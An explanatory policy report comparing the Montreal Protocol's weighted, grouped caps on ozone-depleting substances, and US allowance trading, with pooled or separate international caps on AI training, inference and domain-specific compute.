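# Pooled or separate caps: substance groups in the ozone treaty and compute limits for AI

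## Weighted totals, controlled groups and AI compute

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits how much of certain ozone-depleting industrial chemicals each country may produce and consume. The treaty sorts the chemicals into groups and caps each group's total, weighting every chemical by the damage it does to the ozone layer. A country can make more of one chemical if it makes less of another in the same group, but a cut in one group doesn't raise its cap for another. Researchers have since proposed international limits on the computing power, or "compute", used for artificial intelligence. An agreement could similarly set one limit for all AI compute or separate limits for different uses, such as building models, running them, or developing and running models for a single field such as biology.

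### Chlorine, bromine and the need for weights

The original treaty covered two families of chemicals. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) contain chlorine, fluorine and carbon. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans, to blow foam, and to clean metal and electronic parts. Halons contain bromine and put out fires. They protected large computer rooms, military hardware and aircraft engines.

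Both families are very stable near the ground, which made them useful but also dangerous. NOAA, the US agency for oceans and the atmosphere, describes how they destroy ozone. Because the gases barely react in the lower atmosphere and rain removes little of them, winds eventually carry them up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine and bromine. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃), leaving ordinary oxygen (O₂) and chlorine monoxide. When the chlorine monoxide meets a lone oxygen atom, the two oxygen atoms bond and free the chlorine to react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before some other reaction ties it up. Bromine is much scarcer in the stratosphere, but atom for atom it is about 60 times as effective at destroying ozone.

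A limit in plain tonnes would therefore treat very unequal harms as equal. The treaty addresses this with the ozone-depleting potential (ODP), which compares the ozone loss from a given mass of a gas with the loss from the same mass of CFC-11. CFC-11 has an ODP of 1 by definition, and the annexes to the 1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer give the most destructive listed halon an ODP of 10.

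### Baskets and fungibility

A weighted total is the sum of each amount multiplied by its weight:

Total = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₙqₙ

Each q is the amount of an item and each w is that item's weight. Suppose a lakeside town caps two invented solvents, alphane and betane. The town's chemists think a tonne of betane harms the lake five times as much as a tonne of alphane, so alphane gets a weight of 1 and betane a weight of 5. The local factory makes 100 tonnes of alphane and 20 tonnes of betane, for a weighted total of (1 × 100) + (5 × 20) = 200. The town sets the cap at 150, a quarter below the current total. The factory can comply by making 50 tonnes less alphane, 10 tonnes less betane, or some combination of the two cuts. It can also stop making alphane and raise its betane output to 30 tonnes, since 5 × 30 = 150.

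Fungibility is the extent to which a unit of one controlled thing may replace a unit of another under the same cap. The two solvents are fully fungible here, at an exchange rate of five tonnes of alphane to one of betane, set by the ratio of their weights. A set of things that share a cap is called a basket. If the town had put each solvent in its own basket, with caps of 75 tonnes of alphane and 15 tonnes of betane, the weighted total would still have been 150, but neither solvent could have replaced the other.

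If the chemists are right about the five, both schemes protect the lake equally well, and the single basket is cheaper because the factory can choose the cuts that cost it least. If the true figure is ten, the factory's original output did 100 + 200 = 300 units of harm. Under the single cap, a factory that switches entirely to betane makes 30 tonnes and still does 300 units of harm, although the books show the required cut. Under the two caps, harm falls by a quarter, to 75 + 150 = 225, because each solvent has to fall by a quarter whatever its weight. The drawback of separate caps is that the factory can't choose the cheapest mix of cuts, even in years when the chemists are right.

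The boundary of a basket thus matters as much as the weights inside it, because widening the basket saves money but makes the total depend more on the weights. Even well-estimated weights can mislead, since adding up weighted amounts treats each item's harm as independent of the rest. In ozone chemistry, that is not always true. Over the poles, one of the main destructive cycles begins when chlorine monoxide reacts with bromine monoxide, so the damage from a tonne of halon depends partly on how much chlorine is already there.

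The agreement also has an outer boundary between what it counts and what it leaves out. If the factory switches to a third solvent that the town never listed, its total can fall to zero while the lake gets worse. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) draws a similar boundary for AI by proposing tradable yearly allowances that cover running models but not training them. Under this scheme, a company could use more compute in training to get a model that needs less compute to run, and the extra training would use up no allowances.

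### What compute is

"Compute" can mean the hardware itself or the amount of calculation it performs. The usual unit for the amount is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, while FLOP/s is the rate, in operations per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens the amount to the distance a car has travelled, which makes the rate its speed. An H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Ten thousand of them at full speed would need almost four months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, and longer in practice, because real workloads never keep chips fully busy.

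Training compute is computation that creates or modifies a model. Most of it has usually gone to pre-training, in which a model learns general patterns from a large body of data. Fine-tuning on narrower data and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs, come afterwards. According to the same article, published estimates often count only the final pre-training run. The European Union's AI Act, however, counts everything that improves the model before release, including the generation of synthetic data. Synthetic data generation is hard to classify because it involves running an existing model, which is what most people mean by inference.

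Inference compute is the computation used to run a model after it has been trained, such as when a chatbot answers a question. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute that training took, but the total across all answers is large. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that an average query to a model with half a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. At the 2.5 billion prompts a day that OpenAI was handling in 2025, inference came to roughly 10²⁷ FLOP a year, about the size of the largest training runs they describe. The estimate is rough and probably low, because models that reason at length before they answer use more compute per query. It is still good enough to show that neither training nor inference compute is negligible compared with the other.

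Domain-specific compute is computation for models that specialise in one kind of data, such as DNA or protein sequences. Specialised models can worry governments even when they are small compared with general ones. In 2023 a US executive order, which President Trump later revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for AI models in general and 10²³, a thousandth as much, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Domain-specific compute overlaps with the other two categories, training and inference, because a biology model needs both. An agreement with a basket for specialised compute would have to specify whether training a biology model also counts towards the training basket.

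### Why limit compute at all

AI systems depend on chips, data and algorithms. People can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* lists five reasons to build controls around chips: advanced AI needs compute, large installations are detectable, governments can deny access to hardware, inspectors can measure it, and very few companies supply it. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) adds that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to print them.

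Frontier AI chips can be counted, but not all of them have been yet. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a tally by the research group Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million to an owner. They think investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They also judge that satellites reliably detect data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more but may miss smaller ones.

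Compute caps face a deeper difficulty, because a FLOP has no fixed effect. A tonne of CFC-11 does much the same chemical damage whichever factory made it, whereas better algorithms keep getting more out of each FLOP. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three every year. On that trend, an unchanged cap would after two years permit training runs that would have needed nine times as much compute at the start. Negotiators could lower the cap to keep pace, but they would have to estimate the trend first, and progress in training methods may not match progress in methods for running models.

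### Budgets and thresholds

Limits on compute come in two forms that are easy to confuse. A per-run threshold applies to a single training run or model, while an aggregate cap applies to all the compute a country or company uses in a period.

Under a per-run threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer could train twenty models at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, using 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP altogether, without ever crossing the threshold. Inference would not count. Under an aggregate cap of 10²⁷ FLOP a year, the same developer would reach the cap during the twelfth run. It could instead use its allowance for one run of 10²⁷ FLOP, ten runs of 10²⁶, or, if the cap also covers inference, two runs of 10²⁶ and 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP for serving customers. Only the aggregate cap creates an allowance that can be moved between uses. Under a per-run threshold, training a smaller model than the threshold permits does not free any allowance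 for other uses, so the question of fungibility does not arise.

Most existing rules set per-run thresholds that generally trigger duties instead of forbidding anything. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10²⁵ FLOP, and its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, adopted in 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and that most of the law's requirements bind only companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute and revenue figures, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. A per-run threshold is a sensible way to single out a few models for scrutiny. Its known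 weakness is the abrupt cutoff. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a worry that companies will stop just short of 10²⁶ FLOP.

Draft treaties are stricter but mostly have the same structure. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements or their verification and found that four give numerical limits. All four would prohibit training above a set amount of compute, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP depending on the proposal, and two would also prohibit computing above a set speed. One of the four, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), acknowledges that limits built into individual chips or devices have a related problem, because a developer might split one large training run into many small ones that each stay under the limit.

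Aggregate caps are so far mainly proposals. Barnett describes two versions. One is a budget of operations that resets at intervals, for example 10²¹ FLOP a month for each researcher or developer. The other limits the combined speed of the AI chips an actor may own, for example to 5,000 trillion operations a second, or five H100s. Limiting speed also limits the total operations possible in a given period, so the second version is an aggregate cap too. Five H100s running at full speed for a month can perform at most about 1.3 × 10²² operations. This version also pools training and inference by default, since the owner can use the same chips for either.

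An agreement with an aggregate cap could take one of three broad forms. Under a single cap, a country with a yearly budget of 100 units could divide them among training, inference and specialised models as it likes. Under separate caps, it might get 40 units for training, 55 for inference and 5 for specialised models, and could not use units left over from one category in another. The third form keeps the separate caps but allows limited transfers between some of them. For example, the country might be allowed to convert up to 10 unused training units into inference units at two for one, but not to move any units into the specialised category.

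The ozone treaty is a hybrid of the first two, with free exchange within each group and none between groups. Chemists supplied its negotiators with the weights. No laboratory has an equivalent figure for the danger of a FLOP spent on training relative to one spent on inference. A single cap on raw operations does not avoid this problem, because an unweighted total counts the two as equal.

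## How the ozone treaty groups its substances, and why halons were kept apart

The ozone treaty's rule on exchange comes from a short piece of arithmetic in Article 3, which tells each country how to calculate the totals that its caps limit. In the original 1987 wording, which UNEP's *Article 3* reproduces, a country multiplies its yearly production of each controlled substance by the substance's ODP and adds up the results separately for each group. It does the same for imports and exports. It then works out its consumption of each group:

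Consumption = production + imports − exports

The treaty calls these weighted totals "calculated levels". It caps both production and consumption as a compromise. In the talks run by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the European Community argued for controls on production because a chemical must be made before it can be emitted. Most other delegations preferred a measure that took account of trade.

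The definitions determine what goes into the sum. The consolidated text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) excludes from production whatever a country destroys by approved methods or uses up entirely as feedstock, the raw material for other chemicals. Recycled chemicals don't count as production either, and chemicals already inside a finished product, such as a refrigerator, don't count at all. Since 1993, countries have not been able to subtract exports to non-members from their consumption, so a country that ships 100 tonnes of CFC-11 to a non-member has to count them as its own.

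The treaty's Annex A lists the eight chemicals that the 1987 agreement covered. Their weights in the table come from *The Montreal Protocol*. The estimates of world production, which scientists gave the negotiators in April 1987, come from UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987).

| Group | Substance | Weight (ODP) | World production in 1985 (thousand tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | CFC-11 | 1.0 | 340 |
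| I | CFC-12 | 1.0 | 440 |
| I | CFC-113 | 0.8 | 160 |
| I | CFC-114 | 1.0 | very low |
| I | CFC-115 | 0.6 | very low |
| II | Halon-1211 | 3.0 | about 10 |
| II | Halon-1301 | 10.0 | about 10 |
| II | Halon-2402 | 6.0 | no estimate |

On these figures, halons made up only about 2% of production by mass but about an eighth of the weighted total.

Suppose a country's only producer made 10,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and 5,000 tonnes of CFC-113 in 1986, and the country neither imported nor exported any. Its calculated level was (1.0 × 10,000) + (0.8 × 5,000) = 14,000 weighted tonnes. A 50% cut, which the original treaty required by 1999, leaves 7,000. The producer can then make 7,000 tonnes of CFC-11, or 8,750 tonnes of CFC-113 (since 0.8 × 8,750 = 7,000), or a mixture, such as 3,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and the same 5,000 tonnes of CFC-113 as before. But it can't make any halon, however far it cuts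 its CFCs, because halons have their own cap and this country's 1986 halon total was zero.

If the treaty had put all eight chemicals in one pool, one tonne of halon-1301 could have replaced ten tonnes of CFC-11. The producer could have used its 7,000 weighted tonnes to make 700 tonnes of halon-1301, about 7% of what the world made in 1985. Conversely, a country that gave up 100 tonnes of halon-1301 could have made 1,000 more tonnes of CFC-11.

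### From one pool to two groups

The United States originally wanted a pool of this kind. *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (Benedick, 1987), a briefing memo by the chief US negotiator, attaches the State Department's original negotiating authority from November 1986. That authority called for an early freeze on the "combined emissions" of the most ozone-depleting substances, followed by long-term cuts. The chemicals at issue were CFCs and some bromine compounds.

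Many other countries wanted to begin with a shorter list. UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) describes a session in Vienna in February 1987 where all delegations accepted controls on CFC-11 and CFC-12 but disagreed about the rest. Japan proposed starting with those two and considering others after a scientific review. Canada proposed three lists, with chemicals moving up as their use grew. A chemical would qualify for immediate control once its weighted production passed 2% of a global emission limit. According to estimates presented at the session, the two main halons each accounted for 8.4% of ozone depletion and CFC-113 for 10.1%, so all three were well above Canada's 2% threshold.

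Computer modelling soon weakened the case for the short list. In April, experts met in Würzburg, West Germany, to compare their models' forecasts. As UNEP's *Ad Hoc Scientific Meeting to Compare Model Generated Assessments* (1987) reports, they found that if a treaty covered only CFC-11 and CFC-12, growth in CFC-113 would still add significantly to the chlorine in the atmosphere. They also warned that uncontrolled growth in halons would make the predicted outcome worse. The scenarios they used, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), already included growth in halon use of 11.6% a year from 1985 to 1990.

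Later that month the negotiators met again in Geneva. The United States proposed a freeze at 1986 levels on all fully halogenated substances, explicitly including halons, "weighted collectively" by their capacity to destroy ozone. The scientific working group gave some support to a broad pool, recommending that the treaty consider all the very long-lived, fully halogenated chemicals as a group. Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, reported one major advance, a decision to consider substances in combination. The draft text therefore referred to the "combined" production of the listed CFCs, but it didn't list halons. One delegate objected that UNEP's Governing Council had authorised negotiations only on CFCs, and Tolba agreed to ask for a wider mandate.

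The American position on halons then changed within weeks. In May, the Domestic Policy Council's *Proposed Guidance for Ozone Protocol Negotiations* recommended that the delegation press for broad coverage but treat halons separately, with a freeze and no cuts. Benedick's memo of 9 June summarised a treaty that divided the substances in the same way. On 25 June the White House (1987) officially instructed the delegation to seek a freeze on both families, with cuts of 20% and then a further 30% for CFCs only.

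The change was only half made in July, when Article 3 of UNEP's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol on [Chlorofluorocarbons] [and Other Ozone-Depleting Substances]* (1987) still had countries add all controlled substances into a single sum. The draft listed halons in square brackets, which usually mark text that delegates have not agreed, and a bracketed paragraph gave halons their own later freeze. If the delegates had removed the brackets and changed nothing else, halons would have had a separate freeze and also counted towards the single total that was due to fall by half. The September text resolved this conflict by having countries calculate a sum "for each such Group".

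Sofaer and Negroponte (1987), in *Transmittal to the Senate of the Montreal Protocol*, described the treaty's final terms to President Reagan. Consumption of the five CFCs would freeze at 1986 levels in the seventh month after the treaty took effect, then fall 20% by 1994 and 50% by 1999. Halon consumption would freeze three years after the treaty took effect, with no scheduled cuts.

The final text also added a third halon, halon-2402, but gave it no weight because scientists had not yet agreed on one. A year later they recommended 6.0. Some delegates then pointed out that the halon obligations could not work without this figure, because of what UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1988) calls the "intended basket approach". The negotiators had thus deliberately allowed exchange among halons but ruled it out between halons and CFCs.

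### Defence, fire protection and Japan's CFC-113

One common explanation for the separate group is that halons were harder to replace than CFCs. In *Addressing the Need for Halon Replacement*, Ronald Sheinson, a fire researcher at the US Naval Research Laboratory, recalls telling the EPA this in the 1980s, when it called him for help with the American position. He explained that a refrigerant needs certain thermodynamic properties, whereas a halon also has to interfere chemically with the fire. The chemistry that puts out fires closely resembles the chemistry that destroys ozone, so it is hard to find a substance that does only the first.

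Sheinson wrote well after the event, but the 1987 documents are broadly consistent with his account. The May guidance gives a single reason for stopping at a freeze, "defense uses of Halons". That reason is narrower than a claim that halons in general were irreplaceable. Sheinson thinks most buildings and machines with halon systems didn't specifically need halon. Engineers often chose it because building codes and insurers encouraged it.

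The difficulty of replacing halons explains their lenient schedule better than it explains why they were summed separately. Under a pooled cap, a country could have kept all its halons by cutting its CFCs further. Production figures for 1985 give a rough estimate of the extra cut. Production that year was about 908,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs and 130,000 of halons, or 1,038,000 in total. Halving the total would have left 519,000. If halons had stayed at 130,000, CFCs would have had to fall to 389,000, a cut of 57% instead of 50%. The two-group treaty did not require this extra cut. It allowed 454,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs plus 130,000 of halons, so the overall total would have fallen by 44%.

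In another respect, the separate cap was stricter than a pooled one. Under a pooled freeze, halon production could have kept growing as long as cuts in CFC production offset the increase. A separate freeze would stop that growth once it took effect. Neither the May guidance nor the White House instructions mention this benefit, so it was probably not the main American motive.

The science also gave reason to be wary of exchanging CFCs for halons. Halon damage depends on chlorine, so the working group in Geneva had based its provisional weights on the 1987 chlorine level and warned that more chlorine would mean higher weights. Sheinson says estimates for halon-1301 range from 10 to 16, depending on the model, and that officials fixed the legal weight at 10 because regulation requires a definite number. If 16 were correct, replacing ten tonnes of CFC-11 with one of halon-1301 would have increased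 the damage by 60% while leaving the weighted total unchanged. The July draft cited the lack of data on halons as a reason to consider postponing their control until after a scientific review in 1990, but not as a reason for separate totals. Defence needs are therefore the best-documented motive for the split, and protection against harmful exchanges looks more like a useful side effect.

One explanation for pooling the CFCs themselves is that weighting won over Japan, whose electronics industry relied on CFC-113 as a cleaning solvent. A separate cap on CFC-113 would have forced Japan to halve its use of the solvent, but a shared cap let it keep using CFC-113 if it made deeper cuts in other CFCs, as the producer in the example above could.

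Weighting probably made CFC-113 easier for Japan to accept, and the timing fits. In February Japan wanted to begin with CFC-11 and CFC-12. In April the negotiators agreed to consider substances in combination, and according to the May guidance, Japan had recently accepted CFC-113 as well. But none of these documents gives Japan's reasons, and other things had changed in the meantime. The Würzburg models had shown that a treaty without CFC-113 would not do enough, and Benedick reports that Japan and West Germany credited high-level American approaches with making them rethink their positions. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that weighting was decisive. Weighting also wouldn't explain why halons were treated separately, since a larger pool would have given Japan even more room to choose.

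The treaty was lenient towards halons at first, but it later required developed countries to stop producing them from the start of 1994, two years before CFCs. Sheinson attributes the change partly to growing concern about bromine and partly to convenience. Halons did at least a tenth of the human-made damage, and nearly all of them were used for a single purpose, so ending production in one identifiable industry could bring a large gain. Recycled halons could still protect ships and aircraft, because the treaty limits only new production. The separate cap also made the change simpler, since the parties could set a new date for halons without redoing the calculations for CFCs.

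Once the cap on a group's weighted sum reaches zero, every substance in the group must also be at zero, apart from exempted uses, so there is almost nothing left to exchange. The ability to exchange one CFC for another therefore mattered mainly while the cap was falling, when it let producers decide which CFCs to give up first. Some governments passed this choice on to companies as tradable allowances.

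### More groups, some with only one member

As the treaty expanded, its parties created new groups and left the original two unchanged. UNEP's *Final Report* on an early working group records proposals to control other CFCs with an ODP above 0.1, along with methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride. The parties put the other CFCs in a separate group with its own schedule, even though these CFCs have the same weight as CFC-11, 1.0, and could have been added to the original CFC group.

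The treaty now has eleven groups, spread over five annexes. Annex D lists products, such as refrigerators, rather than chemicals, so it is not in the table.

| Annex and group | Substances | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| A, Group I | Five CFCs | ODP 0.6 to 1.0 |
| A, Group II | Three halons | ODP 3 to 10 |
| B, Group I | Ten other CFCs | ODP 1.0 each |
| B, Group II | Carbon tetrachloride | ODP 1.1 |
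| B, Group III | Methyl chloroform | ODP 0.1 |
| C, Group I | Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) | ODP 0.005 to 0.52 |
| C, Group II | Hydrobromofluorocarbons | ODP 0.1 to 7.5 |
| C, Group III | Bromochloromethane | ODP 0.12 |
| E, Group I | Methyl bromide | ODP 0.6 |
| F, Group I | Seventeen hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) | GWP 53 to 9,810 |
| F, Group II | HFC-23 | GWP 14,800 |

HCFCs were an early replacement for CFCs. They do much less damage to ozone per tonne, but their weights differ widely, so exchanges within the group matter a great deal. One tonne of HCFC-141b (weight 0.11) counts the same as two tonnes of HCFC-22 (0.055). For some less common HCFCs, scientists could give only a range, and the treaty uses its highest value. This is cautious, because a producer can't gain room under the cap by switching to a chemical whose harm scientists may have underestimated.

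Five of the eleven groups contain only one substance, so no exchange between substances is possible within them. Where such a group's cap is a share of its own past use, the weight has no effect, as with the lakeside town's separate caps on its two solvents. A user of methyl bromide, a pesticide, gets the same allowance in tonnes whether the substance's ODP is 0.6 or 6. Negotiators may still want weights when deciding how fast each cap should fall.

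HFCs replaced many of the earlier chemicals. They don't deplete ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and the parties brought them into the treaty in 2016. Their ODP is zero, so the treaty weights them by their 100-year global warming potential (GWP), which compares the warming from a tonne of gas over that period with the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide. UNEP's current *Article 3* requires countries to use GWPs when they calculate levels for the HFC limits.

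HFC-23 has its own group and an additional rule. Factories generate it as a by-product, mainly when they make HCFC-22. Article 3 therefore requires each country to calculate the HFC-23 emissions of every factory that generates HCFCs or HFCs, including gas from leaks, vents and destruction equipment but not gas that the factory captures. Article 2J requires countries to destroy these emissions as far as practicable. If by-product emissions had counted towards the same total as ordinary HFCs, a factory that captured one tonne of HFC-23 could have made room for more than ten tonnes of HFC-134a, a common refrigerant with a GWP of 1,430. Because the emissions are counted separately, cutting them does not make room for other HFCs.

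### Past use in the baselines

The treaty keeps its groups separate, with one official exception. The baselines for some later caps include past consumption of substances from another group. When the parties first capped HCFCs in 1992, they based each developed country's limit on its 1989 HCFC consumption plus 3.1% of its 1989 CFC consumption, according to *Future of Hong Kong International Rights and Obligations* (1993), a British government file. They lowered the CFC percentage to 2.8% in 1995.

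HCFCs have such low weights that even 2.8% of a country's CFC consumption allowed a large tonnage of them. A country that consumed 100,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs and 2,000 of HCFCs in 1989 would have had an HCFC cap of 2,800 + 2,000 = 4,800 weighted tonnes. The 2,800 tonnes based on CFCs would have allowed about 51,000 actual tonnes of HCFC-22, which has a weight of 0.055 (2,800 ÷ 0.055 ≈ 51,000). A cap based only on past HCFC use would have left industry little room to replace CFCs with HCFCs.

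The CFC share is based on consumption in 1989, so this is still not an exchange between groups. How quickly a country gave up CFCs did not affect the amount of HCFCs it was allowed. The arrangement does favour countries that used a lot of CFCs in the past.

The HFC caps are set the same way. Most developed countries start from their average HFC consumption in 2011 to 2013 plus 15% of their HCFC baseline. Most developing countries have later base years and add 65% of their HCFC baseline. Because a developed country's HCFC baseline includes 2.8% of its old CFC use, its HFC baseline includes 15% of 2.8%, or 0.42%, of that use. The treaty therefore has to list GWPs as well as ODPs for the CFCs. For a country that used 10,000 tonnes of CFC-12 in 1989, 0.42% is 42 tonnes. CFC-12 has a GWP of 10,900, so this is equivalent to about 458,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which is enough for 320 tonnes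 of HFC-134a.

A compute agreement could use the same method. For example, it could base a country's inference cap partly on its past training compute, without letting the country later convert training allowance into inference allowance, or the reverse.

### Transfers between countries

Countries can also transfer production allowances to one another, but only within a group. Under Article 2, one country may transfer any part of its permitted production to another for one or more years, as long as their combined production of each group stays within their combined limit for that group. Both must notify the treaty's secretariat of the terms and the period. Originally, at least one of the two countries had to have produced less than 25,000 tonnes of controlled substances in 1986. Sofaer and Negroponte gave the example of small Canadian plants closing because they had become inefficient, with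 American producers making more to supply Canadian users.

The countries transfer weighted tonnes, not a particular chemical. If one country closes a CFC-12 plant and transfers 800 weighted tonnes, the other can use them to make 1,000 tonnes of CFC-113.

The rules for consumption are tighter. Only developed countries can transfer consumption allowances, and only for HCFCs. The country giving up the allowance must have consumed no more than 0.25 kilograms of CFCs per person in 1989, in weighted terms. Members of a regional bloc such as the European Union can meet their consumption limits jointly, and can do the same with their production limits for HFCs.

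While both caps were above zero, two countries could in principle have used the production rule to exchange allowances across groups. One could have given the other 1,000 weighted tonnes of its CFC allowance for 1,000 weighted tonnes of halon allowance. Each would have changed its own mix, but their combined production of each group would have stayed within the original limits. They could also have agreed on any other ratio, because an incorrect weight for halons relative to CFCs could not have raised the total for either group.

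## Trading between ozone-depleting substances in national practice

The treaty binds countries, and each government decides how to pass its caps on to companies. The United States gave companies tradable allowances that let them choose which chemicals to cut. Companies used this freedom largely to keep making CFC-12 while demand for other CFCs fell. How much money this saved is unknown.

### Allowances for a whole group

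EPA published its plan in the Federal Register in December 1987, three months after the first countries signed the treaty. The agency believed that only seven American firms made the eight listed chemicals and that fewer than 20 had imported or exported them in bulk. It proposed to regulate these companies instead of the far more numerous users. Each company would receive an "allocated quota" based on its activity in 1986.

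The final rule followed in August 1988. EPA's (2017) review of economic incentives in American environmental policy lists the recipients of allowances as five CFC producers, three halon producers, 14 CFC importers and six halon importers. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1992), the rule that later replaced this system, explains that there were two kinds of allowance because the treaty caps both production and consumption. A producer needed one of each to make a weighted kilogram, while an importer needed only a consumption allowance. A producer with 20 production allowances and 15 consumption allowances could make only 15 kilograms at first. If it exported five of them to another treaty member, it got five consumption allowances back and could make five more.

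CFC and halon allowances were separate, like the treaty's groups, and a company could change its mix of substances within a group without converting allowances. Unused allowances expired at the end of each control period.

### Section 607 and the 1% deduction

Congress wrote trading into the Clean Air Act in 1990. Section 607, which appears as *42 USC 7671f* in the U.S. Code, treats an allowance as belonging to one substance. A company that wants to make something else has to convert it:

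New amount = old amount × (old weight ÷ new weight)

An allowance for 1,000 kilograms of CFC-113 (weight 0.8) becomes an allowance for 800 kilograms of CFC-12 (weight 1.0). Both allowances must be for the same year and the same group.

In section 607, Congress also required transfers to produce "greater total reductions" each year than would have occurred without them. EPA responded in 1992 by deducting an extra 1% from the company giving up the allowance. The Code of Federal Regulations applies the percentage to the unweighted amount, so the deduction in the CFC-113 example is 10 kilograms of CFC-113, or eight weighted kilograms. It sets a lower rate of 0.1% for some special allowances, including those for CFCs in medical inhalers.

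EPA also considered 0.1% and 2% as the general rate. It wanted the deduction to be at least as large as the error in companies' production measurements, since otherwise it couldn't be sure that a trade had reduced production. In its example, a company with 200 allowances and a measurement error of 1% would aim to make 198 kilograms to be sure of staying within its limit. If it transferred 100 allowances, the deduction would leave it with 99, and it would aim for 98. The buyer would aim for 99, for a total of 197. An industry group replied that measurement error was irrelevant because the safety margin moves to the buyer along with the allowances. EPA largely accepted this but kept the 1% rate.

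The calculation also assumes that the seller would have used every allowance it sold. EPA made this assumption because it couldn't predict what companies would have done without a trade. Suppose the seller had needed only 100 of its 200 allowances. It could sell 99, lose about one to the deduction and still make its 100 kilograms. The buyer could then make 99 kilograms that nobody would otherwise have made. The total would stay under the cap, but the trade would have raised production, which is the opposite of what section 607 requires. EPA reported in the same rule that halon production was well below the permitted amount, so some allowances were going unused.

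### What companies traded

By mid-1991, 34 participants had made 80 trades in the American market. These were presumably transfers between companies, because a company could still change its own mix of CFCs without a trade.

Once companies had to convert allowances to change their mix of substances, the swaps became visible. According to EPA's review, they exchanged 14 million kilograms of CFC-11 and CFC-113 allowances for CFC-12 allowances in 1992. Makers of air conditioners and foam were using less CFC-11 and CFC-113, while demand for CFC-12 held up. The quantity exchanged had grown to 26 million kilograms by 1994, though it is unclear from the review whether this figure is yearly or cumulative.

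The 1992 swaps equaled 6% or 7% of the 200,000 weighted tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals that the country consumed in 1990, a substantial share for a single kind of exchange. A 1% deduction on the swaps comes to only 140 tonnes.

These figures show that companies valued the flexibility, but not that it helped the ozone layer. If each CFC had had its own cap, falling demand might have left some CFC-11 and CFC-113 allowances unused, and users of CFC-12 would have had to cut back sooner. Pooling let companies use those allowances to make more CFC-12. It probably made the transition cheaper, but it may also have kept total CFC production closer to the cap than separate limits would have.

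The best-documented savings are in administration. EPA needed four staff to run the allowance system, while it had expected regulating end uses to take 33 staff and $23 million. Industry estimated its recordkeeping and reporting costs at $2.4 million, compared with more than $300 million under end-use regulation. Most of this saving came from regulating a couple of dozen companies instead of all their customers. A separate cap on each CFC, applied to the same companies, would probably have achieved much of the same saving.

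Trading created some administrative work. Companies asked EPA to check their totals once a year, but the agency insisted that they hold enough allowances before making or importing the chemicals. Because companies could trade at any time, EPA argued that it needed up-to-date balances to make sure nobody sold allowances they had already used. It therefore required daily records and quarterly reports.

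There is less evidence on the cost of the cuts themselves. In 1988 EPA predicted that halving CFC use would cost an average of $3.50 per kilogram, and in 1992 it lowered the estimate to $2.45. The 30% fall may reflect cheaper substitutes as much as trading. No study has estimated how much trading saved, and the saving is hard to calculate afterwards without a published series of allowance prices. The totals for 1992 and 1994 also do not show how many companies made the swaps or how much of the CFC-12 replaced each of the other two chemicals.

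The period in which companies could swap CFCs was also short. According to EPA's *The Accelerated Phaseout of Class I Ozone-Depleting Substances*, the treaty's members agreed in November 1992 to bring the end of CFC production forward from 2000 to the end of 1995. Three and a half years after the 1992 rule, almost no CFC allowances were left to convert.

### Windfall profits and the tax

A cap makes a chemical scarcer and raises its price, and companies that receive their allowances free can keep the increase. *Comments of the Staff of the Bureau of Economics* (1988), from the US competition regulator, the Federal Trade Commission, warned that EPA's system could give producers this windfall. It supported tradable permits but called for the government to auction them, arguing that free permits weaken the incentive to innovate and encourage companies to spend money lobbying for a larger share.

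EPA had suggested either auctions or a fee on free permits. The economists preferred auctions because EPA would not have to guess the right fee. They were less certain about the size of the windfall. It would be small if, for example, customers could easily stop buying the chemicals or lower output made production much more expensive, but the economists had no information on either. They also worried about market power, and suggested that EPA keep the right to reassign permits if a producer hoarded them to raise prices. The concern was reasonable because one company, DuPont, made about half of the country's CFCs, but there is no direct evidence that any company hoarded permits to raise prices.

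Congress chose a tax, which began in January 1990. The tax per pound was a base rate multiplied by each chemical's ozone-depleting potential. The base rate started at $1.37 and reached $5.35 in 1995, when halon-1301, with a potential of 10, was taxed at $53.50 a pound. The tax therefore put CFCs and halons on a single scale, even though their caps remained separate. It raised $2.9 billion in its first five years, according to a World Resources Institute figure that EPA cites.

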